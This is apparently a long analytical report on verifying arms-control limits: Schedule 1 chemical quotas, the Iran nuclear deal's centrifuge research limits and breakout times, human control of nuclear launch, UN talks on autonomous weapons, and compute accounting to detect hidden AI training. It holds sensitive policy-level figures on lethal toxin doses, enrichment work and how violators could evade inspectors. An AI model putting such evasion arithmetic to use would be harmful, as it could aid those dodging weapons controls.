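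Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The group's final five-day session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN secretary-general António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

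### Purpose and quantity in the chemical convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, includes in its definition of a chemical weapon any toxic chemical not intended for a permitted purpose. According to the website of the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention, this exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include research, industry, farming, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

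For many chemicals, inspectors can infer little from the quantity unless they also know the purpose. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but industry now uses it in bulk to make plastics, so a plant with hundreds of tonnes of it may have no connection to weapons. Nerve agents and mustard gas, by contrast, are on the convention's Schedule 1, a list of the most dangerous chemicals. *Annexure on Chemicals*, published by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), gives "little or no use" for permitted purposes as one criterion for listing a chemical there. If legitimate users need only grams of a chemical, a large amount is suspicious even when its purpose is unknown.

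Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex sets the limits for Schedule 1 chemicals. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the annex under the title *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Where | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | 1 tonne at any time, and no more than 1 tonne acquired in any year | Through the facilities below |
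| A "single small-scale facility" | The same | The national limit, with no reaction vessel above 100 litres | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

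At the single small-scale facility, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. These rules help inspectors, who can measure a tank much more easily than they can work out what passed through it last year. They also slow cheating. If each litre of capacity yielded 100 grams per batch, a plant of the maximum size would need 20 batches to make one tonne and 20,000 to make a thousand tonnes.

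Nitrogen mustards are blister agents listed in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and one of them became one of the first cancer drugs. A university laboratory studying them could make 80 grams in its first year without anyone having to declare it or inspectors visiting.

In its second year, the laboratory plans to make 60 grams of one nitrogen mustard and 50 grams of another. The limit applies to the total, so 110 grams exceeds it. The laboratory's government must now approve the facility and send the OPCW a detailed technical description at least 180 days before the work begins. The government must also report each year on what the laboratory expects to make and has made, and accept inspections and monitoring instruments. If the laboratory plans to make 12 kilograms in its third year, it cannot do the work, because only the single small-scale facility may make more than 10 kilograms.

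The laboratory could also break the rules with much smaller amounts. If it made 5 kilograms when its experiments needed only 200 grams, it would be below the ceiling, but its production would not be "strictly limited" to what the research could justify. The small-laboratory exemption does not cover protective work, so the laboratory could not lawfully make even the original 80 grams to test gas masks. Even a single gram would be a chemical weapon if someone made it to poison a person.

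The markers in this example work well only if the laboratory is honest or the inspectors already know about it. A laboratory that made 110 grams and declared nothing would look just like one that made 80. The exemption also applies to each facility separately, so a country with a hundred such laboratories could lawfully make nearly 10 kilograms a year without declaring any of it, although the total would still count towards the country's one-tonne limit. This is probably acceptable for the sake of leaving small-scale research alone, provided that a few kilograms do not amount to a military threat.

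### When a small amount is enough

Small quantities of chemical agent are usually of little use on a battlefield. Wind, heat and gas masks waste most of what an army releases, so chemical warfare takes tonnes of agent. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States nearly 28,000. These stockpiles were tens of thousands of times larger than the convention's one-tonne ceiling on agent held for research and other permitted purposes, so inspectors hardly needed precise measurements to tell research from an arsenal. A state that wanted to rebuild such a stockpile would need to hide large plants, a supply of precursor chemicals, and the shells or bombs to fill.

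Terrorists and assassins need far less. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed at least 13 people on the Tokyo underground with a few kilograms of impure sarin, less than a declared facility is allowed to produce in a year. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers in England used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The limits on bulk agents had worked, but they could not prevent an attack that needed so little. The purpose test already made this use illegal, but the special rules for declaring Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to Novichoks until the parties extended Schedule 1 in 2020.

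Britain blamed the Russian state for poisoning Skripal, and Russia denied responsibility. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two research laboratories, accusing them of helping to develop the Novichok and the chemical that it believes killed the opposition activist Alexei Navalny in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026). In the Skripal case, the marker visible to outsiders was the poisoning itself, which came too late to serve as a warning.

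Toxins such as saxitoxin, a shellfish poison covered by both conventions, raise a similar difficulty. About a milligram of saxitoxin can kill a person who swallows it. A laboratory could make 99 grams in a year without a declaration, which is very roughly 100,000 lethal doses, though nobody could distribute them so efficiently. The chemical convention is stricter about shipping toxins abroad. A state must normally give 30 days' notice before it sends any Schedule 1 chemical to another country, but for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, it need only give notice by the time of the transfer. Negotiators could also have based each chemical's production limit on its lethal dose, but inspectors would then have had to look for milligrams of saxitoxin.

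For living agents, a limit on stocks fails for a different reason. If bacteria double at regular intervals, the time they take to grow from a mass m to a mass M is

t = T log₂(M/m)

where T is the doubling time. With unlimited food and space and a doubling time of one hour, a milligram of bacteria would become 10 kilograms in about 23 hours and a tonne in about 30. If the biological convention had borrowed the chemical limits, a violator could have gone from the 10-kilogram limit to the one-tonne limit in less than seven hours.

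Producing a biological weapon from a seed culture takes time, because the grower has to move the culture through larger and larger vessels, then usually dry it and mill it into particles small enough to inhale. The size of the equipment is therefore a better quantity to watch than the amount of culture, although breweries and vaccine plants also have large fermenters. A trained AI model is more like a seed culture than a nerve agent because its owner can copy it. This is a problem for proposals to limit AI by the amount of compute used in training.

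With a contagious disease, even the equipment may matter little. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so an attacker has to make enough to reach every intended victim. Smallpox does spread, so the first people infected would produce more of the virus. A few vials in a freezer could therefore be used for legitimate research or to start an epidemic, and an inspector could not tell from the quantity which the owner intended.

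## The Iran nuclear deal: limits on research itself

Unlike the biological and chemical conventions, which let scientists study dangerous agents for peaceful purposes, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) restricted even peaceful research. It specified which experimental centrifuges Iranian engineers could run, how many, where, and for how many years.

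Iran accepted these limits in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, began checking the limits in January 2016.

### Better machines and breakout time

A centrifuge spins uranium gas fast, which pushes the heavier atoms towards the wall and leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. A better centrifuge separates more uranium in a year, so a country can make enough material for a bomb with fewer machines or in less time (a shorter "breakout time").

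Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The time a plant needs is

t = S / (N × s)

where S is the work required, N the number of machines and s the work each does in a year. For ten years the deal limited Iran to 5,060 enriching centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* puts the output of each at about 0.8 units a year, which gives roughly 4,000 units for the whole plant.

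The IAEA's rough measure of the material for one bomb, a "significant quantity", is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Producing that much at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, so the plant would have needed about 16 months. Starting with the 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas that the deal let Iran keep would have cut this to about 13 months. With the same stock and the same number of machines, each five times as productive, the plant would have needed less than three months. Better machines would have shortened the time even if their number stayed fixed, so the negotiators limited improvements as well.

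### What Iran could test

*Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), names seven advanced types of centrifuge and forbids Iran to build or test any others. Engineers could spin at most two single machines of each advanced type without uranium. The limits were stricter for tests with uranium, which show how well a machine separates the gas. Some of these tests used cascades, groups of centrifuges connected by pipes so that each stage enriches the gas further.

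| Type | Tests with uranium, first eight and a half years | From then to the end of year ten |
|---|---|---|
| IR-4 | One single machine and a cascade of up to 10 | The same |
| IR-5 | One single machine | The same |
| IR-6 and IR-8 | Single machines, then small and intermediate cascades | Up to 30 machines of each type |
| IR-2m, IR-6s and IR-7 | None | None |

Iran also had to do this research without accumulating enriched uranium. In the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, welded pipes mixed the enriched gas back into the depleted gas after the machines had separated them. The engineers got their measurements, but the uranium left the cascade no more enriched than when it entered.

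Even without that rule, the permitted tests would have produced very little enriched uranium. If each centrifuge did five times the work of an IR-1, a cascade of 30 would take about 45 years to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium. The limits on the number of centrifuges mainly slowed Iran's learning, especially about how advanced centrifuges behave when many run together.

Iran could still design new centrifuges on computers, including at universities. But for the first ten years, it needed approval from the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's parties, to build a prototype of a new design for mechanical testing. The negotiators could set the limit at the first prototype, an earlier stage than the ABM Treaty's limit at field testing, because IAEA inspectors could enter laboratories.

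Other research bans went further. Iran agreed not to do any research for 15 years on extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel or on working plutonium and uranium metal, and not to develop other enrichment methods, such as lasers, for ten years.

The limits on centrifuges were temporary. After eight years, Iran could start making up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year without rotors, the tubes that spin inside them. After ten years, it could make them with rotors. If the deal had lasted, most limits on centrifuge research would have ended in January 2026.

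### How inspectors watched the work

The deal restricted Iran for 15 years to testing centrifuges with uranium at a pilot plant at Natanz, and without uranium there or at the Tehran Research Centre. IAEA inspectors could enter the relevant buildings at Natanz every day. They continuously monitored surplus machines in storage, and electronic seals could alert them if someone opened a container. The IAEA had about 2,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment in Iran, and its cameras there took hundreds of thousands of images a day.

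Cameras at Natanz could not reveal a secret plant elsewhere, so inspectors also tracked centrifuge parts. Iran had to list all its rotor tubes and bellows (flexible joints between sections of a rotor) and declare the equipment that made them. Inspectors numbered and counted the tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges. If Iran had made 200 tubes and inspectors could find only 190, it would have had to explain the other ten. This monitoring was to last 20 years, longer than the limits on testing.

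Before requesting access to a suspicious site that Iran had not declared, the IAEA had to explain its concerns and ask for clarification. After a request, the two sides had 14 days to settle the matter, the Joint Commission had seven more, and Iran then had three to comply. Five of the commission's eight members could decide what Iran should do, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together outvote Iran, Russia and China.

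In twenty-four days, Iran could remove a computer from a building, but not every trace of uranium. This mattered for Section T, another part of the deal.

### Section T

A country with enough enriched uranium still has to design a device that will explode. Section T banned Iran from four kinds of work that would help, and it had no expiry date:

- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
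- systems suitable for a nuclear device that set off explosives at many points at once
- very fast cameras and flash X-ray machines suitable for studying such explosions
- neutron sources driven by explosives, and special materials for them

The Joint Commission could approve the explosive systems and cameras for other purposes, subject to monitoring. Oil exploration, for instance, uses systems that set off explosives at several points.

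The text did not explain how anyone would check these bans. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters in September 2017 that "our tools are limited," in an interview that Business Recorder reprinted. He said Iran had promised declarations or access in other sections, but he saw no such promise in Section T. Russia held that the IAEA had no authority over the section, and its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, repeated this in November, according to TASS. The Western parties and the agency disagreed.

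In *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, Albright and Heinonen (2017) argued for routine inspections like those at Natanz. Iran would declare the relevant equipment and sites, including military ones, and inspectors would visit without first alleging a violation. They noted that Iran had bought high-speed cameras through a German broker and had acknowledged work on explosive systems for non-nuclear uses. They found no public sign that the Joint Commission had approved either, and thought Iran was probably breaking some of the conditions. But the purchases were old and did not show that Iran was still using the cameras.

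In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, Blanc (2017) responded to such criticism by saying that nobody had credibly accused Iran of forbidden work. The agency reportedly believed its ordinary powers covered 90 to 95% of what Section T might require, and it could demand access elsewhere if it had grounds. He expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading. He also opposed an exact list of forbidden equipment, because Iran could then use equipment just below each threshold. Critics of numerical limits on lasers under the ABM Treaty had raised much the same objection.

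Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* adds that a broad ban is useful even without regular inspections. Iran was not allowed to use these technologies at all without approval, so evidence of unapproved use would be enough to show a breach. Governments would not have to argue about Iran's intentions, as they must about a country's intentions under the biological convention. But someone, usually an intelligence agency, has to find the evidence first, and the agency may be reluctant to reveal how it did so.

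Albright and Heinonen had the better argument about cameras and explosive systems. A country can declare this equipment and inspectors can revisit it, and even an incomplete declaration would have given inspectors something to compare with intelligence. Their approach would have helped much less with computer models of a bomb, which can run on an ordinary computer in any office, so visits to declared sites would be unlikely to find them. Such work gives off no visible sign, but outsiders can sometimes learn about it by other means. American intelligence agencies, for example, concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003.

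### After the American withdrawal

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to its limits for another year, then began abandoning them in stages. By November 2019 it had gone well beyond the research limits, according to a summary of IAEA findings by FDD (2019), an American think tank critical of the deal. Iran was enriching uranium in a cascade of 30 IR-6 centrifuges, which the deal would not have allowed until mid-2024. It was also installing 164 IR-6s whose enriched uranium it would keep, and preparing a test site that the deal did not permit.

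The same findings show how closely inspectors could follow research while they had access. The inspectors reported that Iran had spun three IR-4 centrifuges at once in Tehran for twelve days, when the limit was two. The other parties had warning but no way to make Iran stop, since the United States had already restored the sanctions whose removal was Iran's reason for complying.

In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether. Its older safeguards agreement still gave inspectors access to places with nuclear material, so they could visit the centrifuge tests at Natanz until June 2025. They could no longer check the manufacture of parts or compliance with Section T. In June 2022 Iran removed the surveillance equipment provided for under the deal. The agency then lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring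 in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency will not be able to restore that record.

This made a secret plant harder to rule out. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, called the period one of "forced blindness", according to Crisis Group. He asked how negotiators could decide how many centrifuges Iran should leave unused if nobody knew how many it had.

Iran's breakout time is the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer. Estimates of breakout time changed with Iran's stocks of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. In a 2015 letter described by Physics Today, 29 American scientists wrote that Iran had once accumulated enough uranium enriched to 20% to bring its breakout time down to a few weeks. In April 2015, after Iran had diluted or converted much of that stock under an interim agreement, the White House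 estimated two to three months. The Obama administration expected the full deal to extend this to a year. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, said it was probably one or two weeks.

The fall was mainly due to Iran's having begun to enrich uranium to 60% in 2021. Enriching 60% uranium to 90% for one bomb takes only about 60 units of separative work, little more than 1% of the work needed starting from natural uranium. In June 2025 the E3 (2025), made up of France, Germany and Britain, counted more than nine significant quantities of highly enriched uranium in Iran.

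### Knowledge that nobody can take back

Iran could in principle have reversed much of this by diluting the uranium or sending it abroad, and by putting the new centrifuges back into storage. But the E3 had warned in March 2021 that some of Iran's work on advanced centrifuges was bringing "irreversible knowledge gain" (E3, 2021). Grossi told the Financial Times that research was the difficult part of any return to the deal. "You cannot put the genie back into the bottle," he said, according to Crisis Group.

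He had a point, because engineers who have learned to run a large cascade of IR-6s keep that knowledge after the machines are gone. Returning to the old limits would also have left a shorter breakout time than in 2015, since Iran could have built and installed better machines more quickly once it decided to break out.

Iran cannot enrich uranium with knowledge alone, however. Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). Grossi said in March 2026 that attacks had rolled the programme back "considerably", but added, "You can't unlearn what you've learned" (IANS, 2026). Iran would need time, parts and buildings to start again, but would not have to repeat the research.

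A breach of a limit on research needs a faster response than a breach of a limit on stocks. A country that makes too much enriched uranium can still dilute the excess a year later, but one that runs a forbidden experiment for a year keeps the results even if it then stops.

### The position in late 2026

The UN reinstated its earlier resolutions against Iran in September 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reports that by 19 November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and nobody outside Iran could account for the stock of highly enriched uranium. The agency did not know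 the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran's ambassador blamed the attackers for the loss of monitoring.

### Why centrifuge research was easier to check than bomb design

The deal confined uranium tests to one plant, so inspectors did not have to determine what the work was for, a question that makes biological research so hard to judge. During the first ten years, using an advanced centrifuge to enrich uranium anywhere else would have been a violation, whatever the purpose. Centrifuges also need unusual parts made with specialised equipment, so inspectors could track a few kinds of object instead of all of Iranian industry. And because Iran had declared its machines by type, a new or extra one would stand out.

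Uranium also leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, whereas a computer calculation leaves no comparable physical residue. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* describes samples from 2019 and 2020 that revealed nuclear work Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s.

The negotiators allowed computer modeling of centrifuges, because Iran would still have to build and spin one to find out whether a design worked, and inspectors could watch for that. They banned computer modeling of nuclear bombs, although they had little hope of detecting it, because the next visible step might be an explosives test at a military site or a finished weapon.

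The research limits worked for as long as they did largely because centrifuge engineers have to learn from physical machines. AI experiments are calculations, which is a serious problem for proposals to limit AI research, though large experiments may still need a great many chips.

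## Artificial intelligence in weapons and nuclear command

The rules governments are discussing for military AI mostly cover what armed forces may field and how they may use it, rather than research. A program that recognises vehicles in a video can be used by a car maker or in a missile, and its developers need only ordinary computers and chips, whereas Iran's centrifuge engineers needed specialised equipment.

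### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement the two countries had made together.

The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not restrict research, or the use of AI to detect an attack, choose targets or transmit orders. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States had gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing a president's decision as well as carrying it out. Suppose software examines radar data and reports an attack, and a president has ten minutes to respond. This satisfies the 2024 statement because a person still makes the decision, even if nobody had time to check the software's conclusion. It would satisfy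 the 2022 promise only if a person had a real part in assessing the warning.

The two presidents did not define control or set up any way to verify it. Lamberth and Scharre had already concluded that an adversary would probably be unable to observe limits on AI in nuclear command. Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in the 1980s, supports their view. It could transmit launch orders to missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The public learned of it only in 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it. By most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to approve the launch, but a version without the crew would have looked the same from outside.

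Later statements have not added any verification. A US law of December 2024 declared that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it.

Verification may matter less for nuclear command than for most weapons, because leaders rarely want to let a machine decide whether to launch. The main temptation to automate that decision comes from the fear that a surprise attack will kill them before they can respond, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. That fear may lead them to break a promise made in calm times, and the other side would probably not find out.

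### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair developed a draft over the next three years.

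The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The draft treated each stage differently:

| Stage | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Research | No limit, though states should check the legality of weapons they study |
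| Design and development | States must take the limits on use into account |
| Testing | States should run trials, including realistic simulations, before deployment |
| Production, acquisition, storage and transfer | States shall refrain if the weapon has no lawful use |
| Use | Forbidden if the weapon's effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires; otherwise subject to human judgement and control |
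| Later modification | States should review changes that significantly affect how the weapon finds and attacks targets |

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war and already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The UN draft let states keep weapons that could not comply with this law, but only in the minimum quantity necessary for training and for developing countermeasures. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar exemption for protective work, but unlike the UN draft, it sets limits in kilograms and provides for inspections.

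The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a stricter rule in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which would ban developing, as well as using, autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence. The ICRC doubted that such weapons could reliably spare civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also wanted to limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The status of other objects can change within a day. For example, a civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops but not afterward.

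The group weakened the wording of its report before finishing it in the early hours of 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It keeps the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. The United States and Russia spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day and removed a requirement that people review targets identified by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

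Losing the references to design probably changed little for verification, because other states could not have observed the design work. Losing traceability may matter more, because a weapon that records how it reached a decision leaves evidence for an investigator. Developers have to build in this recording before the weapon enters service.

Türkiye wanted research explicitly excluded. Its delegate told the meeting that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and development or require states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

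By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Brazil, Ireland and several African states were in favor, while Russia, India and Türkiye opposed a new treaty. Two diplomats told the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that the United States had formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the draft. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign even a voluntary joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026.

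The convention's members met again in November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Because the members decide by consensus, any one of them could block the proposal. On 21 November they agreed instead to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

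### The same drone with different software

A small attack drone carries a camera, a battery, a warhead and usually a radio. If a person steers it, the drone sends them pictures and they send back commands. To pick its own targets, it needs a chip that can run a recognition model, and software that turns a match into an attack. Some human-steered drones already carry such a chip so they can stay locked onto a chosen target after jamming cuts the radio link. As Lamberth and Scharre put it, a "smart" weapon might look a lot like a "dumb" one. An observer may be able to see the sensors but not the algorithm that uses them.

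Radio silence is an unreliable sign that a drone is autonomous. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that lets a person steer them to the target without any radio signal, so this marker would produce false alarms. It would also miss violations, because an autonomous drone can transmit video throughout its flight while nobody sends it commands.

Whether a drone counts as an autonomous weapon can also depend on the order officers give. On the last evening of the September talks, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" meant one that the people planning or carrying out the attack had identified, such as a particular formation. On the chair's account, if officers see three tanks on a road and send a drone to destroy those three, the officers have chosen the targets. If they send the same drone to destroy any tank it finds within ten kilometres, the drone selects the targets,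 and it falls within the group's description of an autonomous weapon. Someone who later examines a burnt-out tank cannot tell which order the officers gave.

The chair also recorded that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on its purpose or main function. This avoids the arguments about intention that have troubled the Biological Weapons Convention, but software makes capability hard to define. A drone may have a suitable chip while its targeting program is stored on a server at its base. Counting that drone as capable could extend the rule to a large share of modern drones, but excluding it could let an army comply until it installed the program shortly before an attack.

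Breakout time would then be very short. If each update took five minutes, 100 technicians could convert 10,000 suitable drones in a little over eight hours. By comparison, the United States needed two years to install its first missile interceptor in Alaska after leaving the ABM Treaty. An army would still want to test the new software, but it could do much of that in simulation or on a few drones indoors.

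### What outsiders could look for

Military exercises would give the most direct evidence. If observers saw drones find and hit unfamiliar targets with no link to an operator, they would know that the army had the capability. An exercise in which people steered every drone would prove much less, because the army might have other software it chose not to show. States could borrow the counting rule that SALT II applied to missiles, so that a single autonomous attack would make every drone of that model count as autonomous. This would discourage open testing, but it would also misclassify many drones that people steer.

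Published doctrine shows how an army intends its soldiers to use a weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Doctrine is useful for noticing policy changes, but a government can revise it alone. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. Purchasing documents may be more specific. A notice from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase in which governments carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A contract for control stations would suggest the buyer expects people to use them, though many military contracts are secret.

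Counting operator stations also gives a rough limit on how many drone attacks people could have steered. Suppose an army has 20 stations and steering a drone to its target takes ten minutes. Its operators can complete at most 120 attacks an hour. If an observer counts 600 attacks in an hour, at least 480 of them were not steered by people at those stations. However, a station may be a pair of goggles and a handheld controller in a cellar, so the observer can rarely be sure of having found them all.

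The arithmetic is less helpful when people only approve targets. IANS cites an earlier Washington Post report that the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Ten officers always on duty could have spent about 14 minutes on each target, and a single officer less than a minute and a half. The number of targets is not enough to tell how many officers reviewed them, or how carefully.

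Records of who gave each order could answer some of these questions. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep such records under a cryptographic seal and open them if someone questioned an attack. One way to do this uses a hash function H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. After the nth order, the army computes

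hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, H(rₙ))

where rₙ is the record of that order and hₙ₋₁ is the previous result. Each day it gives the latest result to the other side, which learns nothing about the orders from it. If a dispute arises, the army can reveal one record and only the fingerprints of the others. The other side repeats the calculation and checks that it gives the same result as before.

A match proves that the record existed on that day and has not changed since, but not that it was true. A machine could have entered an officer's approval, or the officer might have approved every suggestion without reading it. The army could also leave some attacks out. The victim of an attack could expose the omission by giving the attack's time and place and asking for the matching record. Sealed records would therefore be more useful for investigating attacks than for preventing them.

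### Why armies would resist inspection

Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verification for weapons than for data centres. They rate verification for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are generally optimistic, but make an exception for detailed rules on how mobile devices behave, citing technical limitations and political sensitivity.

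The political barrier is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. Because states cannot learn much about one another's computations without cooperation, Harack and colleagues rely mainly on controls attached to the chips and advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. An army cannot follow that advice with a chip inside a missile. To check the chip's software, an inspector might have to learn what the missile's sensors can detect and what would fool them, which an enemy would also want to know. The missile may also be on a submarine or at the front when the inspector wants to see it again.

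Lamberth and Scharre consider several ways to stop an owner from changing the software after an inspection. The owner could store the permitted code in memory that nobody can rewrite, or build its functions into the chip. A monitoring device on each weapon could also alert inspectors to any change. They warn that such an alert could be destabilising, because if a state updated a weapon to improve it on the eve of a conflict, other states might assume that it had broken the agreement. With permanent code, an army could not correct a fault or respond to a new kind of jamming without replacing the part.

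### Which limits might hold

For Lamberth and Scharre, the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can keep it. States want one more if a weapon seems cruel or destabilising, and less if it is very useful in war. Whether they can keep it depends on four conditions:

- the rule is clear
- states control their own forces well enough to comply
- other states can verify compliance
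- only a few countries need to take part

Human control over nuclear use meets these standards fairly well. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, the basic rule is simple, and few leaders see an advantage in breaking it, but almost no verification exists. Limits on autonomous conventional weapons do worse. The weapons are useful when jamming is heavy or operators are scarce, many countries can make them, and the UN text allows some uses while forbidding others. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow some uses.

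Lamberth and Scharre's most practical suggestion is to regulate something visible, even if it is not the real concern. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whether people or software steer them, so inspectors would not need to read any software. But the ban would also take away the drones steered by people that armies in Ukraine now depend on, and Lamberth and Scharre note that weapons may be easier to ban before armed forces rely on them. A soldier can also arm a civilian drone by attaching a grenade.

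The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, made under the same convention as the UN talks, instead covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whatever their power. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as a success, but it is weak evidence that a similar rule would work for autonomous weapons, because armies had much less to gain from blinding lasers. The chair of the UN talks recorded in September that the group had considered descriptions based on purpose but had not adopted them.

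Accidents could undo even a limit that every government wanted to keep. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain refrained from bombing each other's cities, until German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A fault in an autonomous weapon could have the same effect if the other side mistook it for a deliberate attack. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents at sea for uncrewed ships, drawing on one from 1972. It could set rules for how the ships behave near other vessels, and any nearby crew could observe that behavior.

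## Data centres: telling model training from model use

Training a leading AI model is harder to hide than changing a drone's targeting software, which an army could do in minutes without anyone outside noticing. Training takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, in buildings with large supplies of power and cooling. Several research groups have studied whether an inspector who could not read a company's code could tell from its machines whether they were training a new model or running an existing one.

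Outsiders would look at compute because chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, while algorithms and data sets are easy to copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres later. Inspectors could start at once by counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to check that they stay there. Chips that reported their own location would make this less intrusive, but they would need better protection against tampering.

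### What a verifier would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four subgoals. Suppose a company declares one site with 20,000 chips, all serving customers with a model that has passed the tests an agreement requires. The verifier has to establish that:

- the chips ran the declared model and produced the declared outputs
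- the model did pass the tests, and meets any other rules
- the 20,000 chips did no undeclared work
- nobody in the country has another large collection of chips that could break the agreement

For the third subgoal, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting". The site's 20,000 chips have 14.4 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the verifier can confirm what the chips did for 13.7 million of those hours, 700,000 remain unexplained. At that rate, a forbidden training run that needed 5 million chip-hours could be hidden only if it were spread over about eight months.

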